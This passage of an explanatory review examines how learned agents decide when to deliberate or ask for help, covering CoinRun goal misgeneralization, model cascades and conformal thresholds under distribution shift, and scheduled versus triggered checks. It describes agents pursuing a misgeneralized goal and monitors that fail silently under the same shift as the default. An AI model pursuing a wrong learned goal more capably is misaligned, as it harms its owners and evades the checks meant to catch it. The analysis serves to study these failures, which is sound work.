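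Neither version beat an agent that asked for advice at random, with a fixed chance at every step. The random agent did significantly better than agents using any of the action signals, and about as well as those using the observation signals. Trinh and colleagues think random asking did well because the requests come throughout the level. An agent that asks on 10% of steps and spends ten steps near the coin would have a 65% chance of getting advice there at least once, whereas an agent that asks only at the wall would get none there. The internal-feature version also asked throughout the level, but the researchers found no connection between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

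### Was the coin missing from the agent's features?

Trinh and colleagues trained two meta-policies directly on the test levels to see how much better a trigger could be. Each learned by reinforcement whether to use the weak agent's action or the expert's. Both did far better than all the earlier methods, and better than the expert playing alone. They aren't practical triggers, because a designer can't normally train on the situations the agent will meet later.

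| What the meta-policy observed | Asked with the coin in view | Asked with no coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Weak agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The meta-policy given the raw image learned to ask about the coin, while the one given the weak agent's internal features asked near ledges, where the coin often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that those features don't seem to represent the coin. The agent could earn its reward in training without detecting the coin, so training did little to make its features represent it. If the features don't represent the coin, no trigger that relies only on them can react to it.

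This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Training a classifier to read the coin's position from the features would test it more directly. When Langosco and colleagues traced which parts of the image affected their agent's estimate of future reward, the wall stood out at least as much as the coin, so the coin may have had some effect too. The second meta-policy's success also complicates the explanation. Its features contained enough information to decide when to ask, but it needed training on the test levels to learn to use them.

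The experiment covers one game and one training algorithm, PPO. The 1,000 levels make the results for this weak agent fairly precise, but they give little evidence of how another training run would turn out. Trinh and colleagues conclude that a good trigger must suit the training algorithm, but testing one algorithm can't establish that. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) again found random asking hard to beat in a larger benchmark, but their CoinRun levels varied in difficulty instead of coin position, so this wasn't a replication.

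The misgeneralization itself has better support. Besides Armstrong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and his co-workers reproduced it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

### Planning towards the wrong goal

Even a trigger that fired at the right moment would help only if the deliberation that followed had the right goal. Labiosa and Hanna's planner used the true goal, so it could correct the reactive policy. A planner that takes its goal from the same training as the policy may pursue the wrong goal more effectively, even if its model of the world is accurate.

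PPO trains a value function, called the *critic*, that such a planner could use. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. If a planner used this critic to compare a short route to a coin in the middle with a long route to the wall, it would choose the wall. Further search would only help it find a safer way past the monsters to get there.

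The critic and the policy had learned different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the policy ran through the wall and kept going right on all 114 occasions. A planner using the critic would have turned back, so a mismatch between planner and policy could serve as a signal, though only after the agent had gone past the coin.

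The usual rule of planning when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty can make outcomes worse if an agent has the wrong goal. Suppose the agent values reaching that goal at 10 and succeeds 60% of the time by default. Planning raises its success rate to 95% but carries a penalty of 0.5. The agent plans because planning is worth 9.0 to it, compared with 6.0 for acting at once. If each success does 10 units of damage to its owner, planning raises the expected damage from 6 to 9.5. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) note a similar warning by Ngo and colleagues that making systems more capable in new situations could worsen outcomes if their goals are wrong. In CoinRun, the damage is only a missed coin, and a more skilful agent may even pick up a few more coins by accident.

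A planner can also check its targets before it pursues them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an estimator that can reject "mis-generalized targets" by estimating whether the agent can reach them. This should stop the agent from planning towards impossible places, but the wall at the end of a CoinRun level is easy to reach, so it would probably pass the check.

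### Training on cases where the goals part

The most direct remedy is to include such cases in training. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze with cheese near one corner, where Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

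Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a way to find the informative cases automatically. Their method uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible result on a level and the result the agent gets:

$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta),$$

where $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\theta$. Suppose cheese worth 1 is in the corner in 99 of every 100 levels. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it. Its regret is 0 on the ordinary levels but 1 on the exceptional one. An adversary that picks levels with high regret will therefore keep presenting the exceptional level until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

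They prove that a policy trained to within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within that margin of the best result on any mixture of levels the adversary can choose. In practice the methods only approximate this. On three maze tasks, ordinary training led to misgeneralization until the proportion of levels that separated the two goals reached about 10% in two tasks and about 1% in the third. The strongest regret-based method succeeded at every positive proportion they tried, down to 0.001%.

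That method calculated the best possible score exactly, which can rarely be done outside simple mazes. When the method instead estimated the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on one task. In this task the agent collects keys to open chests, and the wrong goal is to collect keys for their own sake. Levels with many keys and few chests distinguish the two goals, but the agent seldom did well on them by chance. As a result, the method apparently underestimated the best possible score on those levels, and therefore the regret.

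All of this requires a simulator that can produce the informative cases, and a correct reward in those cases. The driver's employer could in principle have moved offices during her training, but a designer would have to think of including such a move.

### Networks pushed to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, makes an ensemble learn different explanations of the same training data. It gives one network several output *heads* that each make their own predictions. Training requires every head to classify the training images correctly, and makes the heads' predictions on unlabelled images from the new situation as statistically independent as possible.

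Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because one head could learn to output the opposite of the other while using the same feature. Each prediction would then determine the other. If instead one head classifies images by the bird and the other by the background, and all combinations of bird and background are equally common, the heads agree on half the images and neither prediction helps to guess the other.

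DivDis then ranks the new images by how much the heads disagree, obtains the correct labels for the top few, and keeps the head that does best. With two heads and 16 labels, it was right 82.4% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. It did less well, scoring 55%, on celebrity photographs in which the misleading feature was only partly correlated with the label. A rival method scored 81% on those photographs when its developers could tune it with labels for the misleading feature.

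In this method, disagreement between the heads works as a signal for when to ask. But the heads learn to disagree on images from the new situation, so someone has to collect those images first. Lee and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, which don't have to choose a long series of actions.

### Asking which goal is right

Armstrong and colleagues applied a related idea to CoinRun. Their agent, ACE, trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, receiving no reward. From the images, it produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted its training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

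The agent could then show a person one picture typical of each candidate and ask which was correct. After this answer and 100,000 more steps of practice on the new levels, it got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59% for the standard agent. A version that didn't ask and pursued the average of the two candidates got it in 65.4%.

The gains are moderate, and part of them may come from the extra practice. The method belongs to a company that took part in the study, and because it is proprietary, other researchers can't easily check how it finds its candidates. The person's answer helped because one of the two candidates was right. If both had rewarded the wall in different ways, choosing between them would not have led the agent to the coin.

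## Whether the trigger fails under the same shift as the default

The CoinRun agent asked for help about as often with the coin out of place as it had in training. That might be a quirk of one game, but there is a general argument that a learned trigger should tend to fail together with the default it guards. The argument has four premises:

1. Training, or a designer, fitted the trigger to past situations.
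2. The trigger computes its signal from features that the agent learned in those situations.
3. A shift that makes the default wrong can also make those features misleading.
4. A second trigger that monitored the first would have been fitted to past situations too.

If all four hold, the trigger is least likely to fire when the default most needs correcting, and extra monitors don't help. But they don't hold for every trigger. For example, Soar detects impasses by a fixed procedure, and a barrier stops the driver whatever she has learned. The argument is also only that a shift *can* mislead the features, so experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

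### Silent errors before and after a shift

Each miss is a silent error. The rate of silent errors is the default's error rate times the trigger's miss rate, the share of the default's errors that it misses. Some made-up figures show how much depends on whether the trigger holds up:

| Situation | Default's error rate | Trigger's miss rate | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5% | 20% | 1% |
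| After a shift, trigger unaffected | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| After a shift, trigger affected too | 40% | 70% | 28% |

Even if the shift doesn't affect the trigger, the trigger misses eight times as many errors as before, because the default makes eight times as many. To keep silent errors at 1%, the trigger's miss rate would have to fall to 2.5%.

Counting alarms might not reveal the problem. Suppose that in training the trigger also fires on 10% of the cases the default gets right. It then fires on 13.5% of all cases, made up of 4% real errors and 9.5% false alarms. If its false alarm rate falls to 2.5% after the shift in the last row, it still fires on 13.5% of cases, now made up of 12% real errors and 1.5% false alarms. An operator counting alarms would see no change, although silent errors had risen from 1% to 28% of all cases.

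### Cascades with degraded pictures

Something like the last row happens in image recognition. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) tested a cascade in which a small network labels a picture and passes it to a larger network if the small network's confidence is below 0.7. Both networks were trained on clean pictures. The researchers scored how well the cascade chose which pictures to pass on, with 0 for choosing at random and 1 for choosing perfectly.

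On clean pictures from ten categories, the cascade was right 92% of the time, and its choices between the two networks scored 0.69. When the researchers added visual noise, that score fell to about 0.35. The larger network was still a good fallback, with 84% accuracy under the mildest noise compared with 67% for the small one, but the cascade often failed to use it. Mitra and colleagues estimate that these failures lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

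The size of that loss is doubtful because some of the figures don't fit together. The cascade's accuracy under noise was at most about 58%, lower than either network's accuracy under mild noise. That is hard to reconcile with choices that were still better than random.

When blur, snow or noise built up gradually over a sequence of 30 frames, the trigger fired less often even though the default got worse. Accuracy fell to 80–85%, and the share of pictures passed on fell from 50.5% to 34–39%. The labels also changed less from frame to frame, so the output looked steadier than before.

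Other kinds of damage did less harm. With weather effects such as fog and frost, the cascade's accuracy stayed at about 75–90%. But on a harder task with 100 categories, severe noise reduced both networks' accuracy to less than 10%, so even a perfect trigger would have made almost no difference.

### Triggers built without seeing the change

Danesh and colleagues compared many more triggers in YRC-Bench, the benchmark in which random asking did surprisingly well. As in the CoinRun study, a trigger decides at each step whether a weak agent (the novice) or an expert acts, and the tasks have changed since the novice was trained. The trigger's designer can use only the novice and the tasks it was trained on.

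The researchers trained and tested over 2,600 policies, using 23 methods in 19 environments that ranged from grid puzzles to a simulated robot arm. No method was consistently good, and the most successful ones came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. An *oracle*, a trigger that had trained on the changed tasks with the expert present, often did far better.

A poor threshold doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. Danesh and colleagues set thresholds without seeing the changed tasks, by training an even weaker novice on a few of the original tasks and having the real novice act as the expert. Choosing thresholds on the changed tasks themselves rarely improved the results much, but replacing the trigger with the oracle improved them substantially in 10 environments.

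Danesh and colleagues conclude that existing triggers are too simple, since most just compare one score with a cutoff. But the oracle was more complex and had also been exposed to the changed tasks, so either difference could explain its advantage. Testing a complex trigger trained only on the old tasks would help separate the two explanations, and the researchers mention this as a promising next step.

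The benchmark gives some support to the premise about features. In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles that observed the raw scene did better than oracles that had only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to act alone apparently acquires little usable information about its own uncertainty. Still, triggers based on the novice's confidence beat a learned novelty detector in 10 environments, so targeting unfamiliar scenes more directly wasn't reliably better.

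### When low confidence is a good reason to escalate

A confidence trigger can choose badly even without a distribution shift. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derive the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. Like the rule for deliberating, it escalates only if the second model's chance of being right about a case, $\eta_2$, exceeds the first model's, $\eta_1$, by more than the penalty for using the second model. A confidence trigger uses only an estimate of $\eta_1$. They prove that it can still do as well as the best rule if $\eta_1$ ranks the cases in the same order as $\eta_1-\eta_2$, as happens when the second model has the same chance of being right on every case.

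Here is a made-up cascade that breaks the condition:

| Kind of question | Cheap model right | Costly model right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Difficult | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

If escalating a question carries a penalty equivalent to 10 points, only the difficult questions are worth escalating. No confidence threshold can select only those, because any threshold under which they are escalated also leads to escalating the ambiguous ones.

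A shift can damage the trigger in two ways. The fast model's confidence may stop matching its chance of being right, which is the problem Jitkrittum and colleagues describe. The slower model may also become good at some of the new cases and bad at others. Their remedy is to train a small extra model to predict the gain from escalating, and they report that it can do much better than confidence alone. But this model learns from labelled examples, so it should help with a shift only if the examples reflect that shift.

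### How a calibrated threshold loses its guarantee

Some thresholds come with a statistical guarantee, usually from a method called *conformal prediction*. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) explain the simplest version in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. A designer records the model's error on each of some past cases that it didn't train on. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the designer uses the 90th smallest error as the margin around each new prediction.

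The new error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds for any model and any distribution of data, but only if the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. As *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out, "distribution-free" in this field doesn't mean robust to a distribution shift. After a shift, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so its error may be much more likely to be among the largest.

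Barber and colleagues show how much coverage a shift can cost. If past case $i$ has weight $w_i$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ measures how much the probabilities change if the new case trades places with case $i$. For independent cases, $d_i$ is at most $2t-t^2$, where $t$ is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. With 99 equally weighted cases and $t=0.1$, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 71%. The real loss may be smaller. It is zero if the shift affects only details that have no effect on the model's errors.

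Giving more weight to recent cases limits the loss when conditions drift slowly. On data about electricity use in Australia, the standard method fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted method stayed near it. But right after a sudden change, there are no cases from the new conditions to weight. On the first morning of the one-way street, for example, every trip the driver remembers is from before the change.

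Another remedy applies to *covariate shift*, in which some kinds of input become more common but the right answer to each stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee by weighting past cases according to how much more common their kind has become. If a kind of case rises from 1% to 20%, each past example of it counts 20 times. This requires knowing the new proportions or estimating them from plenty of unlabelled new cases. It can't work for a kind of case that never occurred before, because there are no past examples to weight.

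Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, used a conformal threshold in a cascade of language models for finance, customer service and law. They aimed to keep the silent error rate, the share of answers that were both poor and unescalated, at or below 5%. It was 4.2% in ordinary conditions and 8.1% after the subject area changed. When the questions became harder, the relative cost rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and quality stayed above 96%, so the cascade apparently used larger models more.

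Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a shift breaks the guarantee, but it is unclear from their description whether they had a guarantee even without a shift. They set the threshold so that about 95% of good answers fall below it, which limits false alarms but not the number of poor answers that also fall below it.

### Asking for help when a mistake can't be undone

A low average rate of errors isn't enough if a single error can be disastrous. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each day has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 days. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent in this position can gradually stop asking for help.

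In their model, the agent receives an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Each round has some chance of ending in catastrophe, and the agent tries to get through all $T$ rounds without one. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own. They prove that if the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

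The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. One of two actions is right in each section, and learning the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. For example, suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and will be wrong about 450,000 times. If wrong guesses carry an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

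The result changes under two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The other, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, $\mu$ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe, and $L$ limits how fast safety can decline with distance. Under these assumptions, an agent can learn from the mentor and ask the mentor for help whenever an input is far from earlier ones. As the number of rounds grows, both its total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks go to zero.

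### What "similar" has to mean

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards, and describe a simple form of the familiarity test. When the agent's default proposes an action, the agent searches its stored questions for cases in which the mentor took *that same action*, and asks for help if the nearest one is further away than a threshold.

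Suppose situations are points on a line, and the agent asks for help when the nearest case supporting its default action is more than 0.2 away. The mentor went left at 2.0 and right at 2.3, and the agent is now at 2.25. If its default is to go right, the nearest supporting case is 0.05 away, so the agent acts. If its default is to go left, that distance is 0.25, so the agent asks. An ordinary novelty detector would classify 2.25 as familiar either way, so this test can catch a wrong default in a familiar situation.

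Whether the trigger works depends on how the distance between cases is measured. The researchers give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would place two spots with very different risks close together. The researchers answer that a better description of the spots would place them far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description.

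But an agent that can measure those distances already has most of what it needs for a good trigger. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes few pixels, so an agent that compared raw images would find the misplaced coin familiar. If the agent instead learned its distance from the same levels as its policy, the argument about shared features would apply again. Plaut and his co-authors concede that their method needs perfect distances, which they compare to needing a perfect novelty detector, and nobody has one.

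The mentor's policy must also stay fixed, so that the same situation always calls for the same action. The changed street fits the model only if the agent's description of the junction includes the new sign. Otherwise, the mentor would be choosing a different action in a situation the agent describes as the same.

Asking can also take a long time to become rare. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the number of questions in $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out the constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 3% of rounds in one dimension, 53% in ten dimensions and 93% in a hundred.

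### Saying "I don't know"

Another approach is to forbid wrong answers. In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced *"knows what it knows" learning*, in which a learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it receives information about the answer. It may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

If there is no noise and only a finite number of possible rules, the learner can keep every rule that fits what it has observed. It answers when these rules all agree and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Each time it outputs "I don't know", the correct answer it then observes eliminates at least one rule. This would work well in CoinRun, where "go right" and "go to the coin" disagree once the coin is no longer at the right end of the level.

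The guarantee holds only if the right rule is among the candidates, and avoiding every mistake can require the learner to say "I don't know" very often. If a lock opens with one of 10,000 codes, for example, the learner may have to say it 9,999 times, because any untried code could be the right one. A learner that always predicted "this code won't open it" would make at most one mistake.

Learning to detect novelty in general also has limits, because the detector has to recognise inputs it has no examples of. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn this in every setting, though it is possible under certain conditions. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and new inputs. If the driver overlooks the small sign, she sees exactly what she saw at the junction last week, and no detector could use that to tell the two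 mornings apart.

### Making the trigger share less with the default

One remedy is to give the trigger a few simple signals instead of the full scene, as Labiosa and Hanna did. A simple trigger needs fewer examples, which matters because a good default makes few mistakes to learn from. A default with a 5% error rate makes only about 50 errors in a thousand cases.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, calculate how many examples a language model needs before a rule that judges each question separately can be trusted to help. Halving the signal's advantage over the break-even point quadruples that number. For FOLIO, a set of logic problems, they had 203 examples and needed about 1,898. A coarse rule that sorted questions into a few groups reduced the average loss there from 0.752 to 0.720, while the question-by-question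 rule had a loss of 0.755. On two larger sets with a clearer signal, the question-by-question rule did better. These results support simple triggers when data is scarce, but the tests didn't involve a shift, so they don't show that simple triggers survive one. A confidence score is about as simple as a signal can be, and it failed in the noisy pictures.

Distance rules, like other novelty signals, can catch errors that the default makes with high confidence. They work best when the input has few dimensions and the distance measure reflects what matters for the task. A designer may be able to provide such a measure for a thermostat or a robot arm, but would struggle to do so for a street scene.

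A separately built monitor helps to the extent that it catches errors the first trigger misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 70% of errors after a shift. If their misses are independent, 49% of errors get past both, but if they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. If the second is instead a monitor that the shift doesn't affect and that still misses 20% of errors, only 14% get past both, again assuming independence. With a default that is wrong 40% of the time, undetected errors then fall from 28% of cases with the first monitor alone to 5.6% with both.

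Any monitor added as a second trigger could also fail under the same shift as the default, but it doesn't have to. Training a second network on the same data is a weak way to make the trigger independent. Up-to-date information from another source is better, such as a traffic service that lists the one-way street or a passenger who read the paper.

Caution, by contrast, can make a miss less harmful without making it rarer. A driver who approaches every junction slowly enough to stop will do less damage if she turns the wrong way, whether or not anything alerts her. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can do nothing when an input looks unfamiliar. The agent can still learn to perform well on inputs from a fixed distribution, though the guarantee is useful mainly in low dimensions. It also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a surgeon halfway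 through an operation and a car in the fast lane both lack.

### Deliberation has to start somewhere

If every monitor needs another monitor, it may seem that no agent could be justified in trusting its trigger. Philosophers have discussed a similar regress about deciding whether to deliberate. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first thinking about what to do and then doing it. People can also think intelligently or stupidly, so intelligent thinking would need earlier thinking of its own. In *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder made the related argument that deliberating is an action people perform for reasons, and that they can't always have deliberated about whether to perform it.

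These arguments show that some deliberation starts without prior deliberation, but not that a learned habit starts it. Nor do they imply that it starts arbitrarily. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, someone can begin to deliberate for a good reason without first thinking about that reason.

They also leave open how reliable the trigger is. A smoke alarm works without deliberation, even in houses its designers never saw, because nearly anything that burns in a house gives off smoke. The feeling that a junction is familiar also arises without deliberation, but it is useless once the street has changed. The trigger's reliability depends on whether its signal still accompanies the problem after conditions change.

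The regress also concerns a single moment, whereas people can prepare their triggers in advance. If the driver reads about the one-way street on Sunday, she can stick a note on the dashboard. On Monday the note will make her stop and think without her having to decide to, though it won't help with changes she hasn't heard about.

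## Deliberating on a schedule instead of on a signal

The note on the dashboard helps the driver only with a change she has already heard about. She could instead check the town's list of road changes every Sunday, whether or not anything on her route seemed odd. This is *fixed-interval deliberation*, in which an agent deliberates each time a set period or number of steps has passed. In *checkpoint deliberation*, an agent deliberates at set stages of a task, as a surgeon might just before making the first cut. In *random deliberation*, an agent has a fixed chance of deliberating at every step. The CoinRun agent that asked for advice at random did at least as well as the agents that used practical triggers.

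None of these methods requires the agent to notice anything, so a shift that would make a trigger fail doesn't affect when deliberation starts. But the agent often deliberates when nothing has changed. For example, on most Sundays the driver will read the list and learn nothing about her route.

### How long to wait between checks

Suppose deliberating once costs $c$, a shift arrives with probability $\lambda$ at each step, and an unnoticed shift costs $L$ per step. An agent that deliberates every $k$ steps spends $c/k$ per step on deliberation. A shift can arrive at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for about $k/2$ steps on average. The total cost per step is

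$$\frac{c}{k}+\frac{\lambda L k}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad k=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}.$$

For example, if $c$ is 10, $\lambda$ is 0.001 and $L$ is 2, the best interval is 100 steps. Deliberation and unnoticed shifts then each add a loss of 0.1 per step, for a total of 0.2. The exact interval isn't critical, since deliberating every 50 or every 200 steps raises the total only to 0.25.

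Now suppose the agent has a trigger instead. False alarms on 0.2% of steps cost 0.02 per step. When the trigger catches a shift, the agent deliberates once and corrects its default immediately. When it misses one, the default stays wrong for 1,000 steps. If $m$ is the miss rate, the cost per step is

$$0.02+0.01\,(1-m)+2m.$$

This is about 0.13 with a 5% miss rate, so the trigger is better than the schedule, but it rises to about 1.03 with a 50% miss rate, five times the schedule's figure. The two are equal at a miss rate of about 8.5%, so a trigger that misses 5% of shifts in testing doesn't have to get much worse before the schedule is the better choice.

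The most important assumption in this calculation is that deliberation finds the change. If each check had only an even chance of finding it, the total for checking every 100 steps would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the planner's knowledge is wrong in the same way as the default, as Robo-Soar's was, scheduled deliberation takes extra computation without correcting anything. The calculation also assumes that two shifts seldom fall between the same two checks and that losses build up steadily, so a single disastrous error would change the result.

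Setting the interval requires an estimate of how often shifts happen, which comes from past experience, as a trigger's threshold does. But a wrong estimate does limited harm. If shifts came four times as often as the designer expected, checking every 100 steps would give a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the best interval.

The assumption that a miss lasts 1,000 steps is pessimistic about the trigger. If false alarms continued at the same rate after a missed shift, they would act as random checks, and one would prompt deliberation after about 500 steps on average. The break-even miss rate would then rise to about 17%. A miss would last 1,000 steps if the trigger fired half as often after the shift. This is possible, since the image cascade passed on fewer pictures as they gradually got worse.

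Checking at random does worse than checking at regular intervals because some of the gaps are long. With these figures, the best probability of checking is about 1.4% per step, which gives a total loss of 0.28. Random checks are still useful when the problem follows its own schedule. If a street is one-way only on weekday mornings, a driver who tries it every Sunday will never find out, but one who picks her days at random eventually will.

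### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Computer scientists studied this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulation in which a robot moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. They also used it to test ideas like the filter override. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and its surroundings. *Introducing the Tileworld* hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to think would depend largely on the environment.

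Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested bold and cautious agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents score by reaching holes before they disappear. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before it reconsidered, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent much of their time confirming that their plans were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they could stop heading for a hole that had disappeared. Bold agents also had more of an advantage when planning took longer.

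The interval formula gives the same pattern. If shifts become four times as frequent, the best interval halves, and if each deliberation uses four times the resources, it doubles. A fixed degree of boldness therefore suits only worlds that change at about the speed the designer expected.

Later researchers replaced the fixed setting with a policy that decides when to reconsider based on the current situation. Under one definition from this work, an agent is optimal if it deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. This definition ignores whether the gain is worth the time spent deliberating. Such a policy also relies on a trigger again, so it can fail when an unusual situation looks ordinary.

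### Correcting at fixed times or after an event

Control engineers face a simpler version of this choice. A periodic controller measures and corrects a system at fixed times, while an *event-triggered* controller corrects it only when a measurement passes a limit. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) compared the two in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, using a quantity that drifts at random and has to stay near zero.

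Their event-triggered controller resets the quantity to zero whenever it reaches $d$ or $-d$. The average time between corrections is $d^2$, and the variance of the quantity is

$$V_{\text{event}}=\frac{d^2}{6}.$$

The best periodic controller, which applies a constant correction from each measurement to the next, has a variance of

$$V_{\text{periodic}}=\frac{3+\sqrt3}{6}\,h,$$

where $h$ is the time between measurements. If both controllers make one correction per second on average, the variances are about 0.17 and 0.79, a ratio of 4.7. Some of this difference comes from the event-triggered controller's ability to reset the quantity instantly. When Åström and Bernhardsson let the periodic controller do the same, its variance fell to 0.5, still three times as high.

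The advantage of event-triggered control was larger in unstable systems, where deviations grow on their own, especially when corrections were infrequent. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) reports that event-triggered control also does better in a class of more complex systems.

These results are good evidence for triggers that respond to the error itself. Åström and Bernhardsson's controller measures the deviation exactly and continuously, and the comparison counts only its corrections. A learned trigger usually has to rely on an indirect sign of error, such as low confidence.

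Periodic control wouldn't necessarily solve that problem. If the sensor got stuck at zero, the event-triggered controller would never act, and the periodic controller would read zero at every measurement and correct nothing. A scheduled check helps with a shift only if it uses information the trigger doesn't have or examines the same information more thoroughly.

### How often language-model agents should plan

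A language model that acts as an agent can write a new plan before each action or keep following an earlier one. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) compared planning frequencies in Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off monsters. They first tested Llama-3.3-70B without further training, then trained a smaller 8-billion-parameter model to choose when to plan.

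| Model | When it plans | Average reward | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, trained on examples | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, trained on examples | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
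| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, examples then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, examples then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The larger model did best when it planned every four steps. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens and was hardly better than never planning. In a second task, where agents had to find a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step doubled back the most. Paglieri and colleagues think constant replanning makes an agent's behaviour unstable.

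The best frequency also depended on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the route-finding task when it planned more often, perhaps because the task was easy enough without plans. It also did much worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with similar markers from its training.

Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because models tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore had the 70B model play 1,024 games, planning at a fixed interval of between 2 and 12 steps in each. They trained the 8B model to imitate these games, with instructions that let it choose when to plan, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its play. The learned trigger therefore started as an imitation of fixed schedules.

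Without those examples, the model did worse when it could choose to plan than when it never planned. Even with them, penalties for planning too often and for other faults frequently made agents in early experiments stop planning altogether. In one later run that let the model move too far from its starting point, the agent planned only once, at the beginning of the game.

The best of the trained agents scored slightly higher than the 70B model planning every four steps (0.387 compared with 0.379) and used 85% fewer tokens, but the two also differ in size and training. The comparison doesn't include an 8B model trained to plan at fixed intervals, so the results show that choosing when to plan can be better than never planning, but not that it is better than a good schedule.

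The experiments also don't test a distribution shift, since the agents trained and played in the same game. Another language model judged that the trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had good reason to abandon a further 41%. About 39% of plans fell into neither group, so the trigger was far from reliable even in familiar conditions.

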